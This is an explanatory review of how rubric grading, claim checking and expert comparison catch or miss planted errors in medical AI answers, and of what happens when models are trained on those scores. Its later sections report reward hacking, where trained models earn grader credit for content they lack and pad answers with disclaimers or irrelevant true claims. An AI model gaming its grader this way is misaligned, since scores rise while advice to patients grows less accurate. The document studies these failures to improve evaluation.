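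HealthBench Professional's short rubrics have few criteria that could catch a particular mistake. Longer rubrics don't solve this by themselves. HealthBench questions with more criteria had fewer ties but no better AUROC, because the extra criteria broke some ties correctly and others incorrectly.

Changing the model that inserted the errors made little difference to the rubrics' AUROC, but changing the model that wrote the answers mattered more. With the same model inserting the errors, the AUROC was 0.608 for o3's answers and 0.664 for those of OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker model. OpenBioLLM's answers were less than half as long, which explained part of the gap. Rubrics may therefore be worst at finding mistakes in the long, otherwise good answers that people are most likely to trust.

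### Which errors escape criteria written in advance?

The results for HealthBench varied widely by type of error. The last column of this table shows how often none of the rubric criteria written for a question were relevant to the error. Three language models judged relevance by majority vote.

| Injected error | Original scores higher | Tie | Paired AUROC | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
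| Under-triage | 73% | 24% | 0.846 | 24% |
| Treatment error | 61% | 34% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | 57% | 39% | 0.761 | 47% |
| Over-triage | 47% | 42% | 0.675 | 47% |
| Omission | 34% | 56% | 0.615 | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31% | 56% | 0.593 | 41% |
| Overgeneralisation | 20% | 70% | 0.552 | 64% |
| Dosage error | 20% | 69% | 0.541 | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 18% | 73% | 0.541 | 79% |
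| Additional diagnosis | 19% | 67% | 0.524 | 80% |
| Threshold error | 16% | 72% | 0.518 | 88% |
| Evidence fabrication | 19% | 66% | 0.516 | 95% |
| Failure to seek information (6 pairs) | 0% | 67% | 0.335 | 33% |

The original scored higher in most pairs for only three types of error: under-triage, treatment errors and missed contraindications. A physician who reads the patient's message can foresee many of these errors, such as failing to send someone with back pain and numbness around the groin to an emergency department.

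Doses are much harder to foresee, because the physician doesn't know which drugs an answer will mention. The team gave the model inserting the errors an example in which someone's asthma has flared up after a chest infection. The original answer recommends 40 mg of prednisolone, a steroid, once a day for five days. The altered answer recommends 5 mg, which would leave the flare largely untreated. Both answers would get full credit on a criterion such as "recommends a short course of oral steroids".

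The same answer also gives the number of inhaler puffs to take, how long to wait before repeating them, and the temperature or lung reading that should prompt a same-day visit. To catch every wrong number, a rubric would need a criterion for each one, and another answer to the same question might use different drugs and numbers. The reviewers unanimously judged wrong doses and thresholds important, but the rubrics did no better than chance at catching them on all three benchmarks.

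The team concludes that missing criteria are the main problem. The figures mostly support this, but a relevant criterion often isn't enough to catch an error. For dosage errors, the relevant criteria alone had an AUROC of only 0.616. A criterion counted as relevant if it referred to the drug, even without giving the dose, but it would have to state the right dose to catch the change from 40 mg to 5 mg.

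### Can a better grader make up for missing criteria?

A rubric could instead include a general criterion such as "all doses are correct", but the grader would then have to know the right doses to catch an error.

An earlier experiment in *When Rubrics Fail* shows how the rubric and the grader interact. It used 490 questions from MedHallu, a dataset in which each medical question has a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The team scored both answers with three kinds of rubric and three graders. The paired AUROCs were:

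| Rubric | Criteria per question | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general rubric for every question | 12 | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
| OpenRubrics, which writes broad principles for each question | About 8 | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| RubricHub, which writes specific facts for each question | About 29 | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

Results depended heavily on the grader with the general rubric, but the small Qwen model did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 when both had specific facts to check. Tailoring a rubric to the question doesn't always help, though. GPT-4.1 did worse with OpenRubrics than with the general rubric, which at least included an instruction to look for factual errors.

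RubricHub's rubrics relied mainly on factual criteria to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. When the team removed those criteria for the hardest questions, GPT-4.1's AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and ties rose from 4% to 39%. However, these results overstate RubricHub's ability because it was given most of the abstract of the study on which each correct answer was based, and a physician writing criteria for a patient's question has no such text. A simple model that checked whether the abstract text supported each answer did about as well as RubricHub.

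On HealthBench, a newer grader detected some errors better. When the team regraded 2,039 pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, its overall AUROC was 0.656, compared with 0.608 for GPT-4.1. Gemini scored 0.780 on additional diagnoses, where GPT-4.1 was near chance at 0.512, but it did no better on thresholds, with 0.539 against GPT-4.1's 0.549. A more capable grader can make better use of a broad criterion, but Gemini still missed nearly all the wrong thresholds when using HealthBench's rubrics.

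### What do criteria for known errors gain and cost?

The team also wrote 13 penalty criteria, one for each type of error, and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the HealthBench answers. The criteria hardly ever penalised an original answer, with one exception. These are the shares of altered answers in which GPT-4.1 found the error it was looking for:

| Error | Found by its own criterion |
|---|---|
| Evidence fabrication | 90.6% |
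| Over-triage | 86.4% |
| Treatment error | 61.8% |
| Additional diagnosis | 59.5% |
| Missed contraindication | 56.8% |
| Under-triage | 43.6% |
| Dosage error | 30.8% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 27.1% |
| Threshold error | 16.7% |
| Overconfidence | 15.1% |
| Omission | 2.2% |
| Overgeneralisation | 1.4% |

The exception was failure to seek information. GPT-4.1 applied that penalty to about 45% of the original answers, so the penalty was useless for finding the injected error.

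The gain on fabricated evidence was also mostly illusory. When the team replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still labelled 29 of them fabricated, often because it treated their dates as being in the future. It also rejected eight of ten real studies from before 2024. GPT-4.1 seems to penalise answers for citing any specific study. Presumably few of the original answers cited one, which would explain why the false alarms didn't show up there. Training on this criterion would teach a model not to cite evidence.

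The other gains look more genuine, particularly for over-triage and additional diagnoses. Errors in doses and thresholds remained hard to catch even when the criterion described the error exactly, because GPT-4.1 had to supply the correct number itself. The criterion for omissions failed almost completely because it didn't specify which critical step to look for. Physicians' own criteria specify the step, so they do better on omissions.

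### A claim check on the errors that rubrics missed

A claim check can look up a number that is missing from both the rubric and the grader's knowledge. To test this, the team built a simplified version of SAFE on GPT-4.1 and ran it on 380 HealthBench pairs in which both answers had the same rubric score. The pairs covered 11 types of error, but not omission or failure to seek information.

The check extracted the injected error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and labelled it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it flagged about 78% (0.887 × 0.875) of errors that had left the rubric score unchanged.

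The check also flagged 55.3% of the same passages before they contained the error, which weakens that result. If it flagged all claims at this rate, it would flag about 18 of the 32 in an average answer, and a reader would have to search through them for the real error.

Some of the flagged originals may have been wrong, since nobody had verified o3's answers. Many were probably true claims that the search failed to confirm. As in VeriScore, a claim that the search results did not address counted as unsupported.

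The gap between the altered and original passages is therefore more informative than the 78%. It was widest for fabricated evidence, where the check flagged all 35 altered passages and 54% of the originals. For dosage errors, it flagged 83% of the altered passages and 56% of the originals. For threshold errors, it flagged 61% and 53%, a difference of three passages out of 36. Both the rubrics and the claim check thus largely failed to detect wrong thresholds, although every reviewer considered them important. The check also added almost nothing on under-triage and over-triage, perhaps because a web search rarely shows how urgently one person needs care.

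### What if the claim check drops advice?

This version of SAFE keeps most medical advice, including doses, intervals and when to seek urgent care. It skips claims about the particular patient and generic advice to consult a clinician.

VeriScore would keep much less. It could extract and test the claim "The usual dose of prednisolone is 5 mg", but it skips instructions such as "take 5 mg of prednisolone each morning". The same wrong dose could therefore lower an answer's score or leave it unchanged, depending only on the wording. The team didn't test VeriScore, so the 78% doesn't measure how many of these errors it would catch.

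Such a filter may miss over-triage errors, which needlessly tell someone to see a doctor urgently. Even the simplified SAFE extracted the injected error in only 64% of over-triage pairs, the lowest rate for any error type, perhaps because the instruction looked like the generic advice that the check skips.

MedScore, from Huang and colleagues, also keeps advice among the claims it extracts. The Oxford team tried to run it too, but it produced about 170 claims per answer, and checking them all would have exceeded their budget.

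### Errors that leave no false claim

Deleting a warning can raise an answer's score on a claim check, because the check scores only the remaining claims, which are as true as before. Suppose the evidence supports 12 of an answer's 15 claims, so its factual precision is 0.80. Deleting a warning that the evidence supported lowers precision slightly, to 11 ÷ 14 = 0.79. Deleting a warning that the search had failed to confirm raises it to 12 ÷ 14 = 0.86.

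David Wu and colleagues evaluated 31 models on 100 real specialist consultations and found that 76.6% of clinical errors were omissions, as cited in *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of omissions in medical answers.

The closest controlled test of checking for truth alone used clinical notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 flawed versions of notes that matched the transcript of a consultation. They removed a fact from 298 and added or altered one in the other 202. Language models then scored the flawed and complete notes, and the researchers measured how often the flawed note scored lower, counting ties as half.

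A model asked only whether the transcript supported everything in the note scored 0.875 on added or altered facts and 0.500 on omissions. Asking it to also look for missing information, answer on a scale from 0 to 10, and repeat the judgment eight times raised its score on omissions only to 0.634.

A model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Fox works for Composo, which uses one of the weaker judges in its own evaluations, so the team had no obvious reason to make such judges look bad.

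*OmitEHR* (2026), a tool for finding omissions in AI-written summaries of hospital care, did better than a general model acting as judge. For each of 25 summaries, two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions that each method found. Both clinicians confirmed 28.4% of the tool's findings but only 6.8% of the general model's.

These methods are harder to apply to advice, because a patient's message, unlike a transcript, doesn't contain the information the answer should include. Rubrics list that information, which probably explains why HealthBench's rubrics were better at catching omissions than dose errors. They still missed most omissions, and over a third of the altered answers were missing something that no criterion written for the question covered.

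Without a physician's list, models are poor at identifying incomplete answers. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge whether answers to patients were complete. On 540 answers that clinicians had reviewed for omissions, AUROCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.56. A clinician relying on the models would have had to read more than 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. With more detailed rubrics and worked examples, the models flagged more answers but were no better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

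Even when a model and the clinicians both marked an answer as incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, a clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the model flagged missing warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. This study used naturally occurring omissions and fairly modest models, so a stronger model might do better.

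### Failure to ask and wrong priorities

There is very little controlled evidence on failure to ask. *When Rubrics Fail* has only six pairs of original and altered answers for this error on HealthBench, 14 on HealthBench Professional and 64 on LiveMedBench. On LiveMedBench, the original scored higher in 20% of pairs and the altered answer in 9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The claim check did not include this error.

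None of the 13 types covers wrong priorities, where an answer includes the right advice but puts it where it is easy to miss. Suppose a reply to the patient with back pain and numbness around the groin lists ten exercises and mentions the emergency department in its last line. Every claim could be true, and the reply would meet the criterion about emergency care unless the physician had specified where the advice should appear. HealthBench's rubric for the bleeding haemophilia patient required a call for help in the first sentence or two, but rubric authors have to think of adding such a requirement.

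Wrong priorities can also lead a model to leave out important advice. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, describes a study by Ismail and colleagues that used a weighted rubric written by clinicians. Models met most of the criteria about administration and communication but often left out emergency referrals or warnings about dangerous treatments. An unweighted score would hide this, because meeting ten minor criteria would outweigh leaving out one warning.

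### Would experts notice?

None of the preference studies in the previous section planted a known error in one of the two answers, so they can't show which errors experts miss. The nearest evidence comes from physicians reviewing single drafts. Biro and colleagues gave them AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some with planted errors. The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so physicians don't seem to share the models' particular weakness with missing information.

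A clinician who skims two answers could easily overlook that they recommend different doses of the same drug, because most pairs differ in many ways. An attentive expert would probably notice and stop to think. An answer might even win votes because of an error, since an invented citation or an extra diagnosis can make it look more thorough.

### Blind spots of the three methods

In this table, cells marked D rest on data and cells marked A rest on argument. The rubric column uses the HealthBench results unless it names another benchmark. "Mostly caught" means the original passage scored higher than the altered passage in over half of pairs, "sometimes caught" means the rubrics did better than chance, and "mostly missed" means they did not clearly do better than chance. The claim-check column gives the share of altered passages, then of original passages, flagged by the version of SAFE that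 keeps advice. Each row has only 29 to 36 pairs, so small differences mean little.

| Error | Rubric | Claim check: altered / original | Experts choosing between two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | D: mostly caught | D: 69% / 62% | A: probably caught |
| Treatment error | D: mostly caught | D: 97% / 61% | A: probably caught |
| Missed contraindication | D: mostly caught | D: 90% / 62% | A: caught if the expert keeps the patient's details in mind |
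| Over-triage | D: sometimes caught | D: 56% / 53% | A: uncertain, as some experts prefer caution |
| Wrong diagnosis | D: sometimes caught | D: 80% / 40% | A: probably caught |
| Overgeneralisation | D: sometimes caught | D: 69% / 64% | A: easily missed |
| Dosage error | D: mostly missed | D: 83% / 56% | A: easily missed when skimming |
| Threshold error | D: mostly missed | D: 61% / 53% | A: easily missed when skimming |
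| Overconfidence | D: mostly missed | D: 69% / 44% | A: may win votes |
| Additional diagnosis | D: mostly missed | D: 81% / 61% | A: may win votes |
| Evidence fabrication | D: mostly missed | D: 100% / 54% | A: missed unless the expert looks up the source |
| Omission | D: sometimes caught | A: missed | A: caught if the other answer includes the missing advice |
| Failure to seek information | D: no clear result (64 LiveMedBench pairs) | A: missed | A: caught if the other answer asks |
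| Wrong priorities | A: missed unless a criterion covers order or emphasis | A: missed | A: probably caught if the other answer puts the urgent advice first |

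## What happens when models are trained on these scores?

An evaluation gives a misleading score when its rubric doesn't cover an error. The consequences can be worse if a developer also trains a model on that rubric, because the model can learn to make errors that the rubric doesn't penalize. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the training score rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

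### How a rubric becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, software gives each answer a reward, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones with high rewards. In mathematics, the reward can come from checking the final answer. Advice rarely has one correct answer, so developers have a grader score it against a rubric.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

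reward = (points of positive criteria met + points of penalty criteria avoided) ÷ total points of all criteria

with penalty points counted as positive numbers. This is equivalent to PRBench's formula for category scores, so the reply to the patient with back pain and numbness would again get 0.54 with the stretches and 0.82 without them.

The training method, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write 16 answers to each question and compares them:

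advantage = (an answer's reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A criterion that all 16 answers meet, or that all 16 fail, doesn't change which answers score higher than the others. If every answer recommends going to an emergency department, the model learns only from the remaining criteria.

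### What does a model learn from a weak grader?

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions with rubrics from RubricHub. Some runs used GPT-4o mini as the grader, and others used the stronger gpt-oss-120b. On medical criteria, GPT-4o mini agreed with a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) 83% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b agreed 92% of the time. The panel also regraded answers throughout training, but its grades didn't affect the rewards.

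Every 25 training steps, the team identified the criteria for which the training grader had just started giving credit and calculated what share of them, weighted by points, all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, according to the panel, most of the model's newly earned points were for content missing from its answers. The share rose similarly on medical questions for versions of the model with two and four times as many parameters.

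With gpt-oss-120b as the grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. A better grader greatly reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. With the weak grader, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say the model lost 25% of its gain, but these scores imply about 20%. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

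The team sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the grader's mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left unexplained. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific point. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls a similar fault "vacuous credit" and reports better results on medical tasks from a method that explicitly checks whether the required information or action is present.

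A developer who watched only the training score would not have known when to stop, because under the weak grader it was still rising at the end. Regrading with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

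A gap near zero means the model already writes much as it would if it were given the rubric. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. But the gap measures only how closely the model follows the rubric, so it can't reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

### Can a strong grader make up for an incomplete rubric?

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the untrained model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong grader. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

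| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Training made the answers more complete but less accurate and much wordier. The damage was smaller on HealthBench questions, where the panel without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

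The size of the reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions, which told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions favour the untrained model. In *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), one of the trained models beat the untrained model in 14% of comparisons under these instructions and in 65% under a different set.

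The direction of the result looks more reliable, at least in medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes similar training of a different model, with two other judges. The judges preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons. On science they disagreed, preferring the untrained model in 1% and 90% of comparisons. Both almost always preferred the trained model on creative and other writing, so training on rubrics evidently doesn't make every kind of answer worse.

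### Do rubrics reward including things too much?

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance in the criteria. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Absence-based criteria cover things the answer should avoid, such as false statements. In a sample of 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics, presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. The imbalance is smaller in HealthBench, at 76.1% and 22.5%, which would fit the smaller decline there.

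The imbalance is understandable, because a physician can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead. But a model that adds another relevant-sounding sentence may earn points and seldom loses any. During training, the weighted share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest kinds of advice to add to any answer. The share for these criteria, such as telling the user to consult a healthcare provider, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

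This evidence is only correlational. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). A claim check that reports only factual precision could therefore miss much of this harm, since a patient may read more false statements even if their proportion stays the same.

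Mahmoud and colleagues did not test their explanation by training a model on more balanced rubrics, and they ran each set-up only once. All the judges were language models. The panel members agreed well with human experts when grading older models' answers on single criteria (macro F1 of 0.79 to 0.81), but that doesn't validate their overall preferences between answers.

Later experiments suggest that the balance of weights is not the whole cause. Ryu and colleagues increased the weight of absence-based criteria, but the trained model still beat the untrained one in only 8.5% of comparisons, compared with 3.1% under the standard reward. Adding two general criteria to the standard reward, that everything in the answer be necessary and that everything be correct, raised the win rate only from 3.1% to 4.3% and left factual correctness unchanged. One possible reason is that nearly all long answers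 fail such strict criteria, and a criterion that every answer fails gives GRPO no training signal.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up points, which lets an answer that lacks the most important advice make up the loss elsewhere. The study tested this before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Training on that reward would therefore do little to teach a model which piece of advice matters.

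### What happens when the reward is factual precision?

Training on a claim check can cause the opposite problem, because a model can get perfect precision by making one safe claim or by making many true claims about something else. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) report that they saw the second behavior in early experiments at Meta. When asked who Leon Wildes is, their model said that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

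Their solution was a reward with three parts:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

T is the number of claims that VeriScore extracts, and F is the number it finds supported. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. λ and μ set the weights of the last two parts. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

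Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights and tested it on six sets of factual questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
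| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Answers trained for precision alone did not become less detailed. Amatya and colleagues suggest this is likely because the precision term, F ÷ (T + 1), itself rewards detail. The extra 1 means that an answer with one supported claim scores 0.5, while an answer with twenty claims, all supported, scores 0.95. The answers did become less relevant, and rewarding detail made this worse. Adding the relevance term solved most of the problem, and Chen and colleagues omit the detail term from the version they present as their main result.

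Amatya and colleagues got much smaller gains when they retrained the method with a tenth of the original training steps. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. In their comparison of five training methods on one model, 36% of the biographies from this method contained true but irrelevant claims. The short run is a weak test of the full method, but it suggests that the relevance term doesn't prevent all padding.

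None of this research was designed for advice, and training on this reward would push the model towards the dangerous warfarin reply. That reply contains two true facts, so the precision term would give it 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. The sound reply yields no claims, so it would get nothing from the precision term, and only 0.1 even if the relevance judge preferred it.

Penalising false claims can also lead to padding. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, warns that a model can lower its rate of false claims by adding true statements of little value. An answer with 3 false claims out of 15 has an error rate of 20%, and adding 15 trivial truths lowers the rate to 10% without correcting any errors. Baichuan-M3's reward therefore gives more weight to claims with more content, and adjusts the penalty according to how well the model does on the main task.

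### Opposite failures in one experiment

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, produced both failures by changing only the reward. They trained Qwen3 4B on 4,000 prompts, with model-written rubrics listing the points each answer should cover. One reward was 1 if every factual sentence in the answer had support and 0 otherwise. Another was the rubric score alone. A third combined them:

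reward = 0.5 × (1 if fully supported, otherwise 0) + 0.4 × rubric score + 0.1 × (1 if preferred to the untrained model's answer, otherwise 0)

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric score | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

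Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the question called for. Rewarding the rubric alone improved coverage but reduced the share of fully supported answers. Training on the combined reward improved both measures over the untrained model, and the same was true for a second model. However, answers were fully supported much less often than when the model was trained for support alone. An answer that covers every point but includes one dangerous falsehood could still earn half the combined reward.

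### Do the remedies of 2026 restore factual accuracy?

Three recent remedies keep the rubric but change how training uses it. Ryu and colleagues add a precision objective called FORK. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* introduces protocol-level rubrics, which group the criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignore some criteria at random. The table gives each study's main medical result for quality. The studies use different measures, so the rows can't be compared directly.

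| Remedy | Measure | Untrained | Standard reward | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision objective | Factual correctness, from 1 to 7 | 4.90 | 3.77 | 4.81 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | Score on HealthBench's consensus criteria | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Randomly dropped criteria (50%) | HealthBench Hard score late in training, from a stronger grader | – | 28.2 | 30.1 |

**The precision objective** comes closest to restoring factual accuracy. FORK splits an answer into sentences. Each criterion that the answer meets has one credit, which it shares equally among the sentences that helped to meet it. A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold set by the grader, so sentences that repeat one another get little. The grader also judges whether each sentence is correct. Precision P is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, recall R is the ordinary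 rubric score, and the reward is

(1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

where a β above 1 gives recall more weight. With β at 1, an answer with 6 good sentences out of 10 and a rubric score of 0.8 earns 0.69. Ten sentences of padding would lower that to 0.44, while the standard reward would stay at 0.8. Unlike VeriScore, FORK keeps advice, since it scores every sentence of substance.

FORK's answers averaged 3,533 characters, compared with 9,195 for the standard reward and 2,432 for the untrained model, so the gain in accuracy did not come from saying as little as possible. GPT-5.4 rated FORK's answers more complete than either of the others and better than the untrained model's in 68% of comparisons, but no person checked these ratings. During training, the grader judged correctness without searching for evidence, so the model could still learn errors that the grader marked as correct.

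**Protocol-level rubrics** recover part of a different loss. A language model sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups that match stages of care, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. Suppose one group contained all three positive criteria for the patient with back pain. A reply that met the two criteria worth fewer points but never mentioned the emergency department would earn 0 of the 20 points instead of 10.

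The consensus criteria measure whether an answer gets the main decision right, for instance by stating an emergency referral clearly. Grouping recovered about 38% of the drop in this score under the standard reward, so the score still fell during training, but more slowly. Grouping also raised the ordinary HealthBench score. Shortening answers by 42% under the standard reward recovered almost none of the drop, so penalising length is unlikely to be enough. The study didn't directly measure the accuracy of the advice. The nearest evidence is a medical exam, where the model scored 65.2% before training, 62.6% after standard training and 65.1% with grouped criteria.

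Training with rewards may not be the best use of the data. When the team instead trained the model to imitate example answers released with the rubrics, it scored 66.3 on the consensus criteria, higher than the untrained model. But imitation also lowered some other scores, including a larger model's score on a test of graduate-level science, which fell 12 points.

**Randomly dropping criteria** slows the decline but doesn't stop it. At each training step, Yang and colleagues leave out 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria and score all 16 answers on the rest. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns points only some of the time, while a generally better answer earns points whichever criteria remain. When no criteria were dropped, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2 and averaged 28.2 late in training. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 31.5 and averaged 30.1. On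 science questions, the late average improved from 50.4 to 57.4, but the score still ended about 16 points below its peak.

Dropout works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. If two criteria overlap and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only about 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together added another 0.8 points on medical questions and 1.5 on science. Most of these results come from single training runs, and differences this small could be chance.

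The stronger grader in this study also used a rubric, so the results don't show whether dropout reduces false statements that no criterion covers. Dropout can't add missing criteria to a rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts, and a developer could combine such repairs with any of the three remedies.

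## How can the methods be combined?

Rubrics and claim checks miss different errors, so it makes sense to use both. An evaluator then has to decide how far good advice can make up for a false claim. Adding the two scores lets a high score on one offset a low score on the other. A gate fails any answer with a serious error, however good the rest is. Reporting the scores separately leaves the decision to the reader.

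### Adding, gating or reporting separately

Suppose two answers are about treating the patient who needs 40 mg of prednisolone a day for an asthma flare. Answer A is thorough and clear but gives the dose as 5 mg. Answer B is plainer and gives the right dose.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Supported claims | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Factual precision | 0.95 | 1.00 |
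| Average of the two scores | 0.925 | 0.85 |
| Gate for wrong doses, then rubric score | Fail | 0.70 |

Answer A has a higher average score than B but fails the gate. Changing the weights hardly helps, because B only ties with A when factual precision has 80% of the weight. If the scores were reported separately, many readers would see 0.90 and 0.95 for A and still choose it, so they would also need a list of serious errors.

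GAPS, the rubric test based on clinical guidelines, already has such a gate. The safety-adjusted ranking that Elhassan and colleagues propose does not, so when both answers are dangerous, one can still win.

In *EnterpriseVal*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) use a weighted index to rank AI systems and a gate to decide whether a company may deploy one. Each measure in the gate has a minimum and a target, which the company sets before it sees any results. A system that falls below any minimum fails, and one that misses a target can run only with extra safeguards. They argue that strengths may offset weaknesses in a ranking, but not when a bank is deciding whether to rely on a system.

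In their pilot, two models drafted credit memos for a bank, and which model scored higher depended on how the measures were weighted. With equal weights, Llama 4 beat Gemini 2.5 by 2.59 to 2.45. With more weight on unsupported statements and citations, Gemini won by 2.62 to 2.37. However, the second set of weights adds up to 1.15. If the other four measures share the remaining weight so that the total is 1, Gemini still wins, but only by 2.38 to 2.31.

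This gate applies to a system's average results, so it can't replace a check on each answer. Gemini passed easily with 1.6% of its sentences unsupported, but one of those sentences could contain a dangerous figure.

### What if the claim check flags sound answers?

When a check acts as a gate, every false alarm fails an answer. The claim check in *When Rubrics Fail* flagged 55.3% of passages before they contained an error, so using it as a gate would fail many sound answers.

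Suppose 1,000 answers each give one dose, and 50 of the doses are wrong. At those rates, the gate would fail about 42 of the 50 answers with a wrong dose and about 528 of the 950 with a right one. A clinician would have to review all 570 failed answers to find the 42 errors, about 7% of them. An answer with three correct doses would pass only about 9% of the time if the false alarms were independent. The real figures may be better, because some of the flagged originals could have been wrong.

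The gate could instead fail an answer only when evidence contradicts one of its claims. Search results rarely contradicted the claims VeriScore checked outright, so this rule would probably fail far fewer sound answers. But it would pass most invented studies, because no source is likely to mention them.

Without the unusable criterion on failure to seek information, the penalty criteria in *When Rubrics Fail* would make a gate with few false alarms but many missed errors. GPT-4.1 often flagged an error under the wrong criterion, which wouldn't affect a gate that rejects any answer meeting at least one criterion. Among answers with a treatment error, for example, 72.5% met a criterion meant for some other error. But for wrong doses, the intended criterion caught 30.8% and the others 22.6%, so the gate would reject at most about half of those answers. For wrong thresholds, it would reject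 at most about a fifth.

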